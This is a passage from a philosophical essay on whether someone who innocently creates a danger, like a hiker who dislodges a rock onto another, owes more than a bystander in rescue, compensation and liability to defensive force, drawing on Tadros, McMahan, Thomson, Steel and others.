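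The majority compared the shipowner to a starving man, who may take food without guilt but must pay for it when he can. They also said that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown her against the dock, or if the lines had parted without negligence and she had drifted into something. The majority held him liable because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. Judge Lewis, dissenting, thought the damage was an inevitable accident and that putting out new cables shouldn't change who had to pay for it.

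Keating thinks it unfair for the shipowner to benefit from damaging the dock and leave the dock owner with the cost. Steel adds that if the shipowner didn't have to pay, the dock owner would have to bear a substantial loss merely to protect someone else's commercial property, which goes far beyond the duty of easy rescue. Steel even thinks the dock owner could have refused to let the ship stay if he had known the shipowner couldn't pay, provided nobody's life or safety was at stake.

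Writers also disagree about whether the shipowner did something wrong. Gardner treats the case as a trespass and thinks a justified wrong still calls for repair. Keating denies that there was any wrong, because the crew had no duty to cast off in the storm. Steel mostly sides with Keating, since a shipowner who has paid for the damage to the dock has nothing to feel guilty about. But Steel thinks that if I had to destroy your home to save my life, we might well say I had permissibly wronged you.

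On either view, the decision doesn't help Ben much, because Ana didn't use his leg to protect anything of hers. She is more like the owner of the disabled ship, who would have owed nothing on the majority's reasoning.

### Risks that people share

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, offers a principle that covers accidents as well as deliberate damage. A victim is entitled to compensation for injuries from a non-reciprocal risk, one greater in degree than the risks the victim imposes in return and different in kind from them. People who fly over houses endanger the people in them, who don't endanger the aircraft. Two pilots flying near each other impose similar risks on each other, so neither can recover from the other without showing negligence. Fletcher thinks *Vincent* would have come out differently if two sailors had tied their ships to the same buoy and one ship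 had damaged the other.

He defends the distinction by arguing that, among people who share a risk, strict liability would only exchange the risk of an injury for the risk of having to pay for one. If Ben and Ana both hike, Ben walks above other people on some days and below them on others, so he can't easily object to the danger that hikers pose. Ben would have a better case if he lived at the foot of the slope and never went up it.

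Fletcher then asks whether the person who created the risk has an excuse, and one possible excuse is that she couldn't have known about the danger. Ana may have this excuse even against the man in the cottage. If so, she doesn't have to pay for his leg.

But the argument about exchanging risks has a different result when someone is about to drown. If hikers had to free anyone trapped by a stone they dislodged, each would exchange a small risk of drowning for a small risk of an awkward climb and perhaps a broken wrist. That exchange is good for all of them, and it doesn't depend on knowing in advance which stones are loose. It is less clear that the duty should fall on the hiker who moved the stone when someone else is just as close. Choosing her saves time because she is easy to identify, but drawing lots would be fair too.

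### Accidents as a cost of doing business

Keating's fairness argument works best for organised activities. In 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 5.7 brought down Sandra Ladra's chimney in Oklahoma and severely injured her legs. Abbas begins *Businesses, Technological Innovations, and Responsibility* with her lawsuit against several companies that were fracturing rock underground nearby. American lawyers generally have to show that such companies were negligent. Abbas argues that companies should compensate the people they harm even if they took every reasonable precaution.

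An engineer who builds one battery-powered car may be lucky and never cause a fire. A company that sells thousands of them knows that some will burn, and goes ahead because it expects a profit. Abbas thinks that such a company chooses to cause harm in a way that an individual normally doesn't. If it doesn't have to pay for the damage, it keeps the profits and leaves the costs to strangers, which was also one of Epstein's complaints about the negligence rule.

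Suppose Ana is a guide for a company that leads thousands of walks a year. The company can predict that a stone will eventually hurt someone, and can add a little to the price of each ticket to cover it. This seems a good reason for the company to pay for Ben's leg, but it isn't a reason for Ana to pay if she is walking on her own. The company's duty to pay also doesn't explain why Ana should be the one to climb down, unless dealing with falling stones is part of her job, as Adams would say.

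### When nobody benefits

If fairness requires people to pay because they benefited, they shouldn't have to pay when they gained nothing. Steel thinks this can't be right. If the crew had damaged the dock in a reasonable attempt to save the ship and she had sunk anyway, her owner should still pay. We could count the expected benefit instead, but then the principle loses an attractive feature. Someone who pays out of an actual gain may end up no worse off than if he had caused no damage, but the owner of the sunken ship will be worse off.

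Steel suggests looking instead at whose interests made the damage permissible. The crew were allowed to damage the dock because the shipowner's property was in danger, so the shipowner must pay, whether or not the attempt to save that property succeeds. In a trolley case where someone permissibly kills one person to save five, the five would owe compensation to the dead person's estate. A stranger who injures somebody to rescue a third person has at most a reason to compensate.

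But most of what we do is permissible partly because we have an interest in doing it, and most of it carries some risk to others. Ana was allowed to go hiking because she has an interest in living as she likes, so the principle might make her pay after all. Steel considers two ways of limiting the principle. We could require payment only from people who are allowed, as an exception, to harm someone intentionally or knowingly. Or we could exempt the ordinary risks that nobody can avoid imposing. Steel doubts that driving would count as an ordinary risk. Walking on a path probably would, but walking on a steep hillside above other people might not.

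Even without these limits, the principle can't explain the duty that interests us most. Suppose that Ana was searching for a lost child, rather than hiking for pleasure, when she stepped on the rock. The child's interests, not hers, made the risk worth taking. On Steel's principle, the child's family might have to pay for Ben's leg. But it would be strange if Ana therefore had no more reason than Cai to lift the rock. So if she has a special duty to get Ben out of the water, it doesn't seem to depend on her having benefited from the step.

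Steel also points out that we can benefit from an injury we did nothing to cause. Suppose an out-of-control vehicle hits the car in front of mine, which keeps it from hitting me. If benefiting is what matters, I might owe the driver in front something. Steel tentatively concludes that benefiting from a harm gives us a reason to compensate the victim, separate from the reason we have when we caused the harm.

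### A plural account

The legal philosopher Adam Slavny also thinks no single principle is enough. His book *Wrongs, Harms, and Compensation* (2023) gives four grounds for a duty to compensate, which Fornaroli sets out and criticises in *Making Up for What?*. A wrongdoer must compensate because he gave too little regard to the values behind his duty and now has to give them more. Some people were allowed to act as they did only on condition that they would compensate anyone they hurt. Some must compensate to reduce the total harm they have caused, even though they weren't at fault. And fairness can place the loss on those who benefited most from a risk or could most easily have avoided it.

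Slavny rejects the continuity thesis as an account of what wrongdoers owe, but applies something like it to innocent people. He accepts the view, common in the literature on self-defence, that even a non-responsible threat must bear more than a bystander to limit the harm. If she causes harm without having borne that much, he thinks she must compensate the victim afterwards, up to the same amount. Suppose Ana had a duty to sacrifice up to £1,000 worth of equipment to keep the rock off Ben's leg. Then she owes up to £1,000 towards his treatment, even if it costs £20,000.

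This result is more moderate than making her pay for everything or nothing. Slavny also applies it to involuntary bodily movements, so the woman who faints against the rock has the same duty as the woman who steps on it. But he derives the duty to repair from the duty to avert, so someone who doubts that Ana must do more than Cai to save Ben will reject the first step of his argument.

Fornaroli does doubt it, and thinks an innocent threat is just a bystander who is well placed to help. Suppose the threat could reduce the harm by a certain amount at cost *C*, and a bystander could reduce it by twice as much at cost *C* + 1. Fornaroli finds it plausible that the bystander should act. This seems right, but people who believe in a special duty can agree, because such a duty can give way when someone else can do much more good. To test whether the threat has a special duty, we need a case like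 Ana and Cai's, where the threat and the bystander can do the same good at the same cost.

Fornaroli also objects that nobody can have a reason to do, or not to do, what she can't control. This is a strong objection to the claim that a person had a reason not to fall, but it doesn't apply once she has landed on someone and can get up. So Slavny's view is easier to defend when an innocent person can still stop the harm than when she learns of it only afterwards.

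Fornaroli's remaining complaint is that Slavny's duties have little in common. One depends on the wrongdoer's attitude to certain values, another on avoiding doing harm, and another on a fair division of costs. The duties may simply be that varied. But Fornaroli reasonably asks why, if the aim is to divide costs fairly, we should consider only the injurer, the victim and whoever benefited. A rich stranger could pay for Ben's leg more easily than Ana could. Fairness is a reason to choose Ana over the stranger only if we already think that her connection with the injury matters.

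### The chest of money

Early in the eighteenth century, the German jurist Christian Thomasius asked why, if I may injure an insane attacker to defend myself, I may not take some of his goods to pay for the damage he does. Steel gives a modern version of the argument. I reasonably but mistakenly think that you are attacking me, and I am about to injure you to defend myself. You can stop me only by throwing a chest of mine, which contains £10,000, at me. Suppose that you may do this, but you fail and I injure you. Steel finds it unclear why you may not then take the £10,000 if you need it to undo the harm.

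In *Culpability and Compensation*, Steel considers whether it makes a difference that throwing the chest prevents an injury, while taking the money repairs one. As with the poisoner, Steel doubts that this matters much, and notes that courts also award money for painkillers, which prevent future pain.

It might also matter that someone who takes compensation uses another person as a means, while someone who fends off an attack only removes a danger. People sometimes use this distinction to explain why we may not push a man off a bridge to stop a train that would kill five others. Steel replies that compensation uses a person's property, not his body, and that its purpose is to ensure the victim is no worse off because of the risk that person created. This differs from taking money from a stranger who had nothing to do with the injury.

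To apply the argument to Ana, suppose that Ben sees the rock coming and can stop it only by wedging her rucksack under it, which will ruin the camera inside. It seems that he may do this. If the only rucksack in reach were Cai's, and it also held a camera, Ben might be allowed to use that too, because a camera matters much less than a leg. But Cai could then reasonably ask Ben, or Ana, to replace the camera. If Ana has no such claim against Ben, she was liable to bear a loss that Cai was not. Anyone who finds it obvious that Ben owes Ana nothing for her camera has some reason to think that he may ask her for the same amount if the rock hits him. The argument will not persuade anyone who thinks that he should replace her camera as well.

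The argument also depends on how far we may defend ourselves against innocent people, which is controversial. And it supports only a moral claim. Steel thinks the law might reasonably protect faultless people from ruinous bills, for instance by paying victims out of public funds. German law takes a middle course in some cases. Under section 829 of the Civil Code, someone who causes damage while unconscious may have to pay what is fair in the circumstances, but he keeps what he needs to live on. The courts consider how much money each party has.

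### Luck

An old complaint about strict liability is that it punishes bad luck. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge, quoted with approval the view that an injury from an unavoidable accident "is but the misfortune of the sufferer." Abbas sets out the argument behind this view. It holds that a person is responsible only for what she could choose or control. Someone who takes precautions is choosing not to harm anyone, so on this argument she isn't responsible if she harms somebody anyway.

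Neither Ana nor Ben had any control over whether the rock rolled, and if she doesn't pay for his leg, he will. Ben would then bear the loss because of bad luck. The critic therefore can't defend that outcome by appealing to luck alone, and needs a further reason for favouring Ana over Ben.

*Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* (Keating, 2006) points out that negligence rules also depend heavily on luck, using a story from Jeremy Waldron. Two drivers, Fate and Fortune, each look away from the road for a moment at a shoe sale. Fortune gets home safely. Fate hits a motorcyclist, who will need a wheelchair for life, and has to pay him $5 million. Such mistakes are common. A 1970 US government study found that an average good driver in Washington made at least nine errors in five minutes. If we can accept that one careless driver pays millions and the other nothing, we can't reject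 strict liability just because luck affects who pays.

Keating goes further, arguing that strict liability can reduce the effects of luck when it applies to large activities. A haulage company, for instance, can treat accidents as a regular expense and spread the cost over all its journeys, so that neither the victim nor a single driver is ruined. Steel adds that the luck objection weakens as a risk becomes easier to avoid. If very safe self-driving cars were cheap and widely available, people who chose to drive themselves would have less reason to complain about paying for their accidents. Neither reply has much force in Ana's case, because she cannot spread the cost over thousands of walks and could have avoided the risk only by staying off hills. The luck objection is therefore strongest against making her pay the whole cost of Ben's leg.

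The objection is much weaker against requiring Ana to rescue him, since whether she does so is still within her control. It is bad luck that she has to choose, but bad luck also brought Cai to the stream, and we don't think it excuses him from an easy rescue. The objection regains some force if Ana would lose a hand in the rescue, because a single careful step would then have led her to lose far more than a bystander would have to give up.

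## Deciding how much cost the creator must bear

If Ana could free Ben only by losing a hand, we would need to know how much stronger her duty is than Cai's. Writers on self-defence have seldom asked this kind of question because they usually focus on whether someone may kill the person who poses a threat. In *Causation, Culpability and Liability*, the legal philosopher Victor Tadros suspects that this focus has distracted them from smaller differences. One person may have to give up more for a victim than another, even if neither has to die.

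### The falling man's leg

Tadros tests this with a case he calls Well Variation. A tornado blows a man down a well, and another man is standing on a mattress at the bottom with a ray gun. If the man at the bottom does nothing, the falling man's body will kill him. He can save himself only by forcing the falling man to steer his body away, or by forcing a bystander to push it aside. Either of them would suffer the same injury if forced.

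Nobody is to blame for the danger, because of the tornado. The falling man doesn't need anyone to break his fall, because the mattress would have let him land unhurt in an empty well. He and the bystander could avert the threat at the same cost, so we can ask whether one of them must accept a higher cost than the other.

Tadros thinks the bystander may have to give up a finger to save the man at the bottom, but not a leg. He thinks the falling man must accept losing a leg, and finds the opposite view clearly false. He argues that each of us is entitled to be the main beneficiary of our own body, so other people may not take my blood or my labour just because they could use them. In return, I must bear more than others do of the burdens that my body creates. The bystander has no such responsibility for the falling man's body.

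Like Woollard's view of the body, this reason would cover Ana if she had fainted and fallen against the rock. It fits the original case less neatly, because a rock trapped Ben rather than her body. But her foot moved the rock, and it would be odd if she owed Ben more for falling on him than for knocking something onto him. Tadros doesn't settle how far the reason extends. If a tornado blows a second man into the first and knocks the first down the well, Tadros isn't sure whether the second man's duty weakens after they collide.

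Michael Otsuka argued in 1994 that there is no moral difference between a bystander and someone who, like the falling man, endangers another without exercising agency. In *Nonresponsible Killers* (2018), McMahan defends a revised version of this argument and holds that the falling man need bear no more cost than an uninvolved person who could avert the same threat. If the bystander need not sacrifice a leg to avert it, the falling man need not either.

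McMahan asks how the falling man can be responsible for what his body does if he isn't responsible for the threat it poses. We sometimes hold an army officer responsible for a soldier's wrongs, but usually because the officer could have prevented them or because we want other officers to be more careful. Neither reason applies to the falling man. Tadros could reply that being responsible for something can simply mean having to deal with it, as parents are responsible for a window their child has broken. But parents have usually chosen to take on the care of their child, and nobody chooses to have a body.

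McMahan also tests the idea with a story about a society whose doctors can temporarily remove people's brains while they repair their bodies. A villain is about to drop a stranger's brainless body on someone, and I must bear some cost to prevent it. McMahan feels slightly inclined to say that I must bear more if the body is mine, but thinks this is only squeamishness about being involved in a killing. He compares it to the relief of a student whose dog died on the way to the vet to be put down.

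The student's feeling does look like squeamishness, because the death was good for the dog, and nobody could have complained if the vet had caused it. But the man at the bottom of the well can complain. If he asks the bystander for help, the bystander can at least answer that it isn't his own body that is falling, which the falling man can't say. If either of them could save him by losing a finger, it would be strange for them to toss a coin to decide who should. But a reason that settles who should lose a finger may be too weak to require anyone to lose a leg, so McMahan could accept a small difference between the falling man and the bystander and still reject Tadros's verdict.

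The falling man can also complain that he would have kept his leg if nobody had been in the well. Frances Kamm, whom McMahan quotes, would answer that the falling man is "in an inappropriate relation to the other person" and should bear more of the burden of correcting it. McMahan replies that the falling man is no more responsible for having threatened first than for threatening at all. This seems right, but it shows only that he isn't at fault, and Kamm never claimed that he was. The dispute is over whether he has a reason to give up more just because his body is about to crush someone. I'm not sure whether people owe more when a danger comes from them or merely feel worse about it.

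### A rule for costs

We can turn Tadros's verdicts into a rule. Let *c* be the cost to the person who could help, *h* the harm that threatens the victim, and *p* the chance that helping will avert it. The person must then help if

*c* ≤ *k* × *p* × *h*,

where *k* is larger for someone who created the threat than for a bystander. If Otsuka and McMahan are right, *k* is the same for the falling man as for the bystander.

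Suppose that losing a finger counts as 5, losing a leg as 30 and losing one's life as 100, and that *k* is 0.1 for a bystander and 0.4 for the falling man. These numbers are invented to show how the rule works. When helping is certain to save a life, the bystander's limit is 0.1 × 1 × 100 = 10, and the falling man's is 0.4 × 1 × 100 = 40. If steering away has only an even chance of working, the falling man's limit drops to 20.

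| Loss | Bystander, certain to save a life (limit 10) | Falling man, certain to save a life (limit 40) | Falling man, even chance (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger (5) | must accept | must accept | must accept |
| Leg (30) | may refuse | must accept | may refuse |
| Life (100) | may refuse | may refuse | may refuse |

On these numbers, the falling man must risk his leg only if the chance of success is at least 75 per cent. Other numbers would also fit Tadros's verdicts. The bystander's *k* could be anything from 0.05 to just under 0.3. If the falling man needn't give up his life, his *k* could be anything from 0.3 to just under 1. Kamm and Helen Frowe think that someone in his position must bear more than a bystander but need not accept death, at least if he doesn't intend the threat.

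The value of *k* determines how heavily a person may weigh his own losses. A bystander with a *k* of 0.1 may count a loss to himself ten times as heavily as an equal loss to the victim, and the falling man may count his two and a half times as heavily. Oliver (2018), in *Liability and Culpability*, similarly understands liability as a reason to give less weight to the liable person's interests. But Oliver is mainly concerned with people who choose to attack others, and extending the idea to someone picked up by a tornado requires a further argument.

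Under the rule, a broken wrist may also fail to distinguish Ana from Cai. Most people would rather break a wrist than lose a finger, so if Cai must give up a finger to save Ben, he must presumably accept a broken wrist too. The lost hand is a better test because Ana may have to accept it if her limit is as high as the falling man's, while Cai may refuse.

The rule gives less plausible results when the cost is a risk. If a one-in-ten chance of dying counts as 10, the bystander has to accept that risk to save a stranger. The falling man would have to accept a 40 per cent chance of dying, which seems too high for someone who has done nothing. We could avoid this by counting a risk of death as worse than its average cost, or by deciding that losing a leg counts as less than 30 and lowering the falling man's *k* to match.

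Adding up victims causes a similar problem. With a *k* of 0.1, a bystander would have to die to save ten people, and with a *k* of 0.4, the falling man would have to die to save three. Tadros, in *Duty and Liability*, thinks that a bystander must give up his life if that is the only way to save the rest of the human race, but one can agree without thinking that ten people are enough. The rule is therefore most reliable when there is a single victim and we know what the helper would lose.

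### Raising and lowering the limit

Creators of threats shouldn't all have the same *k*, partly because some chose to act and others didn't. McMahan thinks that a careful driver whose car goes out of control has a weaker claim to be spared than the falling man, because she chose to impose a small risk on other people. He compares her to a gambler who leaves the casino with losses while others leave with winnings.

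Christie, in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, objects that a gambler knows what counts as losing and roughly how much he could lose. The driver knows that she might hurt someone, but not that she would then lose some of her moral protection, since philosophers still disagree about whether she would. Christie adds that the comparison could equally support the opposite conclusion, because everyone who imposes a risk could be said to gamble that they won't be the person a victim can most easily use to save himself. So the driver's choice may be a reason to expect more of drivers in general, but it doesn't explain why we should expect more of her than of a driver whose car stayed on the road. To explain that, we also need the fact that her car is about to hit someone.

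If both facts matter, the driver's *k* should be higher than the falling man's, say 0.6. It should still be below 1, because the accident was so unlikely that Tadros finds it unpalatable to claim that killing her would not wrong her at all.

The choice also has to be the person's own. Frowe thinks that someone who intentionally endangers another must accept even death to avoid killing, even if he isn't responsible for his intention. This could apply to a child soldier whose captors have drugged and lied to him. McMahan sees no reason why an intention should matter more than a movement of the body if the person is responsible for neither. I think he is right, and that the child's *k* should be no higher than the falling man's.

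Foreseeability matters too. In one of Tadros's cases, a man reversing out of his drive unknowingly crushes a baby that his neighbour has left under the wheel. The man had no reason to check, and Tadros doesn't hold him morally responsible, but thinks he must apologise to the mother even if he misses an important job interview to do it. So when nobody could have foreseen the danger, a person's *k* should be lower than the driver's but higher than a bystander's.

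Tadros uses the same story to show that *k* should fall as the connection to the harm becomes more remote. The man was driving to the shop because his wife had asked for eggs for a recipe she saw on television. She has less reason than he does to respond to the death, the television chef has very little, and the chef's great-grandparents have none. Tadros admits that he has no theory of remoteness, though he thinks one is hard to do without.

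The cost a person must bear also depends on the part they play in the threat. Barry explains in *Material contribution, responsibility, and liability* that Frowe expects less of indirect threats than of direct ones. She thinks that Ollie, an indirect threat, must accept more than a trivial cost, but not a high one, to avoid blocking Vicky's escape.

Benefiting from the act that led to the danger may raise the limit further. Suppose I have given money to a charity for twenty years, with no reason to suspect that it is a front for criminals who are planning to kill people. Tadros thinks I have a stronger duty to prevent the killings than someone who never gave, and that my duty might be stronger still if I had worked for the charity for pay. He compares this to the common view that countries which grew rich by burning fossil fuels should bear more of the cost of climate change, even for emissions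 from before anyone knew the danger. But benefit can't be necessary for a higher *k*, since the falling man gains nothing from his fall.

There is a limit to the cost a creator must bear, even if they both contributed to the threat and benefited. In another case, Tadros imagines that I have earned a great deal over many years by building a remote-controlled plane for the government. The plane's material interferes with the controls in a way nobody could have predicted, and it is about to kill you. Tadros thinks I have a duty to avert the threat, but need not jump in front of you or steer the plane into myself.

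Some people also have less control over their choices than others. A hiker who steps on the rock while light-headed from the altitude makes a choice, but a poorer one than usual, so her *k* should probably be a little lower than Ana's. Tadros doubts that any simple formula could capture everything that affects what people must do for one another, so *k* is best understood as shorthand for a judgment about all these facts together.

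A person's *k* can also change while the danger lasts. Suppose someone shoves Dirk against the cart, which starts it rolling, and Dirk then ignores the button for the fence, as Abel did. Barry thinks Dirk becomes responsible for the continuing threat, though he wasn't responsible for starting it. Dirk is then no longer an innocent creator, and Vicky can ask more of him than before.

### Several innocent creators

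Suppose Ana and another hiker, Finn, stepped on the rock at the same instant, and each has a limit of 40. They have to take turns holding the rock off Ben, and the longer either of them holds it, the more it damages that person's hands. If the total damage would be 60, neither has to bear it alone, but both must help because each would bear only 30 if they shared it equally. A second creator can therefore make a rescue obligatory when it would have been too much to require of one. If the total were 90, Ana and Finn would reach their limits at 80, and Cai might have to bear the last 10.

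Equal shares seem less fair if one creator is more responsible. Suppose that Finn fainted and fell on the rock as Ana stepped on it, and that her limit is 60 because she chose to walk there, while his is 40. The total cost is 50, and they could divide it in at least four ways:

- Equally: 25 each.
- All to the more responsible person: Ana bears 50 and Finn nothing.
- In proportion to their limits: Ana bears 30 and Finn 20.
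- So that each is equally far below the limit: Ana bears 35 and Finn 15.

Tadros holds that, other things being equal, if we may harm either of two people to avert a threat and one is significantly more liable, we should harm that person. This supports giving Ana the whole cost, but that is harsh if she is only slightly more responsible than Finn, because she would be injured far more than he would. Tomlin, writing about defence against several attackers, argues that we should consider how harm is distributed among them, including how far each person's share falls below the most that would be proportionate. One way to apply this to innocent people is to divide the cost so that Ana and Finn are each 25 below their limits. If Finn isn't much less responsible than Ana, that seems fairer than having him bear none of the cost.

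The victim might also have to share the cost. In *Dividing Harm*, Øverland (2011) argues that innocent aggressors must take on more than bystanders, and that they must accept a fair share of the harm, or of the risk if the harm can't be split. If a fair share meant an even chance, the falling man might have to accept a coin toss between his own life and the other man's. This is more than the rule allows if his *k* is 0.4, even if we count a risk of death at its average cost.

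Many costs can't be split. If only one person can reach under the rock, and that person will lose a leg, Ana and Finn should toss a coin if they are equally responsible, and perhaps use a weighted lottery if they aren't. Whoever escapes the injury should then help the other, for example by paying part of the medical bills. If the loser of the toss refuses to go, the other must still rescue Ben, provided the cost is within his or her limit, because Ben has a claim against both of them.

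A lottery doesn't always justify making someone bear more than the limit. Tadros describes five people running from a tiger that will kill them all unless one of them stops to fight it. They draw lots, and Bertha loses. Tadros thinks she must stop, even if she never agreed to the draw. But she would have died anyway, so the lottery leaves her no worse off than if nobody had stopped. Ana and Finn, however, would both survive if they left Ben in the stream. They may toss a coin to decide who loses a leg to save him, because that loss is within each person's limit, but nobody can require them to toss a coin to decide who dies for him.

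### Mistakes in applying the limit

The most common mistake is to treat a higher limit as no limit at all. If Ana must do more than Cai, it doesn't follow that she must do whatever it takes, or that only her death would excuse her. The falling man may have to give up a leg without having to give up both legs and his sight. We also can't assume that an innocent person's limit is no higher than a bystander's, because Tadros and McMahan disagree about this.

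The creator must bear costs up to the limit only as far as the rescue requires them. Barry distinguishes the cost a person is responsible for bearing from the cost the rescue needs. If Ana can lift the rock with a branch and get only her boots wet, she doesn't have to bear any more than that, even though her limit would have included losing a leg. If the only possible rescue would exceed her limit, she still has to do less costly things that might help, such as shouting for other hikers.

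We can also make a mistake about *p*. Suppose Cai is already climbing down and will certainly save Ben. Ana's help would not change Ben's chances, so *p* would be zero and the rule would require nothing of her. But the rule determines only how much she must bear if Ben needs her, not which of them should have gone.

Finally, *k* measures only how much a person must give up, so a high *k* would not settle whether the poisoner must help her victim or the strangers in the pond.

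## Deciding whether the duty may be enforced by force

Suppose lifting the rock takes two people, each of whom will lose a finger. Cai is willing, but Ana refuses. Cai could threaten to throw her car keys into the stream unless she helps. If that failed, he could drag her down the bank and jam her hand under the rock to prop it up. Whether he may do this depends partly on whether Ana is liable to the harm, that is, whether he could inflict it to save Ben without wronging her.

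Liability differs from a lesser-evil justification, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a runaway trolley. An engineer can turn the trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one workman. If she may do so, it is because five deaths are much worse than one. The workman keeps his right not to be killed, so a slightly better outcome would not justify killing him, and many people think somebody owes compensation for his death. But if a man tries to murder you out of jealousy, you may kill him when necessary, even though this saves only one life. He has no claim to compensation and may not fight back.

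A person can be liable to harm without deserving it. If someone deserves harm, there is a reason to harm him even when everyone could escape unhurt. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan treats liability as a matter of distributing harm justly when somebody has to bear it. A blameless person could therefore be liable if it would be less just for anyone else to bear the harm.

### From duty to liability

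According to Tadros, the common claim that a liable person has forfeited her right not to be harmed explains nothing, because it only restates that harming her doesn't wrong her. In *Duty and Liability*, he gives British income tax as an example of liability without forfeiture. From 2010, people who earned more than £150,000 a year paid 50 per cent on the excess. Someone who unexpectedly earned that much did nothing to forfeit the money, but she had a duty to pay the tax, and the state could make her pay it.

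Applied to Ana, Tadros's argument has four steps:

1. Ana has a duty to save Ben, even though this will cost her a finger.
2. Other people may enforce the duty.
3. Nobody can have both an enforceable duty to bear a harm for some purpose and a right not to bear it for that purpose.
4. So Cai does not wrong Ana by making her bear it, and she is liable to it.

If Tadros is right, Ana can be liable even if she hasn't refused. He imagines a bystander who has a duty to give up a finger, but not a foot, to save a child from drowning in a pond. If the bystander refuses, you may push him in so that the child can clamber out, although he will lose the finger. Tadros thinks you may also push him in if he is paralysed from the neck down and won't agree to it. You may do the same, he thinks, if the bystander is unconscious and has refused nothing, because he would have the duty if he were awake.

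If this is right, Cai could use Ana's hand as a prop even if Ana had fainted. That looks less like enforcing a duty, since Ana would not be failing to do anything. But the argument doesn't depend on this case, because in the actual case Ana is awake and refusing.

The second step is easier to doubt. Libertarians deny that anyone may force a person to carry out even an easy rescue, and Tadros notes that some writers, perhaps including Kant, leave enforcement to the state. Some duties plainly aren't enforceable, such as the duty of gratitude to the stranger who let you break her arm. So it matters why Ana has her duty. If doing more than a bystander must do is a kind of generosity, as Wolf's comparison suggests, Cai may force Ana to do only as much as he would have to do himself. But if Ben can count on hikers to deal with the stones they dislodge, he has a claim against her. Because his life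 is at stake, it is hard to see why he or Cai may not use some force to enforce that claim.

Tadros also compares defence with compensation. A court official who makes someone pay the damages she owes doesn't wrong her, and Tadros sees no reason why making her prevent the injury should be different. Jonathan Quong thinks liability to defensive force and liability to pay compensation may have different grounds, and Steel raises problems for using the ethics of defence as a guide to the ethics of compensation. Even without the comparison, it would be odd to have a right not to do what others may make you do.

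The argument makes Ana liable to force only up to the limit of what she owes Ben. If she need not die for him, it does not justify killing her. Most writers on self-defence start instead by asking whether someone in danger may kill the person who endangers him, and they disagree most about cases where that person is not at fault.

### Falling Person

Tadros adapted his well case from one of Robert Nozick's, which has no mattress or bystander. In Nozick's case, Victim can save himself only by vaporising Falling Person with his ray gun, and she will survive the fall if he doesn't. Many people think he may vaporise her.

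Judith Jarvis Thomson defends this kind of verdict in *Self-Defense* (1991). She begins with a case in which a villain has drugged a driver into temporary madness, and the driver is trying to run you over. The driver is not at fault, but killing you would still be impermissible, and at most he would have a complete excuse. You therefore have a right that he not kill you, and he will violate it unless you stop him. Thomson concludes that he lacks a right that you not kill him.

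In Thomson's next case, a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff towards the deck where you are sunbathing. You can save yourself only by shifting your awning, so that he falls to his death on the road. Thomson thinks you may shift it, since a person can violate a right without fault or agency. Philosophers call this the causal account of liability, because a person is liable if she will otherwise cause a death that she has no right to cause.

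But several critics object that on Thomson's view a falling stone would violate the rights of the person it hits, since it has no right to kill anyone either. McMahan (2005) argues in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* that morality cannot constrain a boulder or a charging tiger, and that it can constrain a person only when she is acting as a responsible agent. Thomson's defenders can reply that Falling Person is a moral agent and a stone isn't, so only she can have duties. People also sometimes fail in duties through things they don't control, such as forgetting a lunch they promised to attend. But someone who forgets a lunch could have written it down, whereas Falling Person had no such chance and can do nothing to keep the duty while she is falling.

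The causal account also has trouble with people like Ollie, who was sitting in Vicky's way. Someone who maliciously blocks Victim's escape from a fire is plausibly liable to force. Frowe argues that if violating a right requires neither fault nor agency, someone who blocks the escape innocently must be liable too. But Thomson herself says that we may not kill the innocent blocker.

Otsuka and McMahan defend the responsibility account. On this view, people are liable only if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, meaning a threat of harm to which the victim is not liable. Otsuka suggests that responsibility requires people to be of sound mind, in control of their actions and aware that those actions are dangerous. Falling Person is not in control, so she has the same protection as a bystander. McMahan (2018) adds that killing her is not the lesser evil either, except perhaps if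 she would soon die anyway.

Quong and the legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan agree that Falling Person isn't liable. On Ferzan's culpability account, people are liable only if they are blameworthy for an unjust threat, and Falling Person isn't blameworthy for being blown down a well. On Quong's moral status account, people become liable by treating others as if they lacked rights that they in fact have, and Falling Person isn't treating Victim in any way.

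McMahan finds some support in tort law. If the fat man landed on you and only broke your leg, he says, no form of strict liability would be strict enough to make him pay. The German rule on damage caused while unconscious comes close to doing so, but it requires only what is fair given the person's means, which is much less than giving up his life.

### Conscientious Driver

Driver, a careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control, differs from Falling Person because she chose to drive. On the causal account, her choice makes no difference, and Pedestrian may blow up the car because Driver will otherwise violate Pedestrian's right. Ferzan thinks that Driver is not liable, because she did nothing blameworthy.

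McMahan thinks that Driver is liable to be killed because she chose to drive and so imposed a small risk on others. He accepts that Pedestrian could also have prevented the accident by staying at home, and that the moral difference between the two is slight. But only one of them can survive, so he thinks it fair for the one who imposed the risk to bear the whole harm. If Pedestrian could save herself with only a minor injury to each of them, she might have to do that, and killing Driver instead might wrong Driver.

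Seth Lazar objects that doing something mildly risky and then having bizarre bad luck is not enough to cost someone the right not to be killed. He also doubts that Driver and Pedestrian differ much in responsibility, since Pedestrian could foresee that a car might go out of control near her. Perhaps they should toss a coin. McMahan can answer that walking beside a road exposes only the walker to the risk, whereas driving imposes it on others. This is a reason to favour Pedestrian, but if the difference in responsibility is as slight as McMahan admits, a lottery weighted a little against Driver would reflect it better than Driver's certain death.

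McMahan's verdict is also uncomfortable when Driver has a good reason for her journey, such as driving an ambulance to an accident. He sees why we would hesitate to call her liable, but he finds no principled place to draw the line between her and people who are driving a child to the doctor, a sick dog to the vet or themselves to a philosophy colloquium. He also thinks that no driver is justified on the facts if the car is about to kill a pedestrian. He would presumably say something similar about Ana, whether she was searching for a lost child or hiking for pleasure. But the lack of a sharp boundary could equally lead us to exempt all these people.

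Quong exempts Driver. He argues that because careful driving benefits people in general, we have no right that others refrain from it. Driver's permission to set out therefore didn't depend on assuming that Pedestrian lacked rights. Someone could reply that even if Pedestrian can't demand that Driver stay at home, she may be able to demand that Driver bear the harm when the drive goes wrong. This reply seems strong when the harm is a broken arm, but it isn't clear that anyone can demand a life on the same basis.

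### Cell Phone

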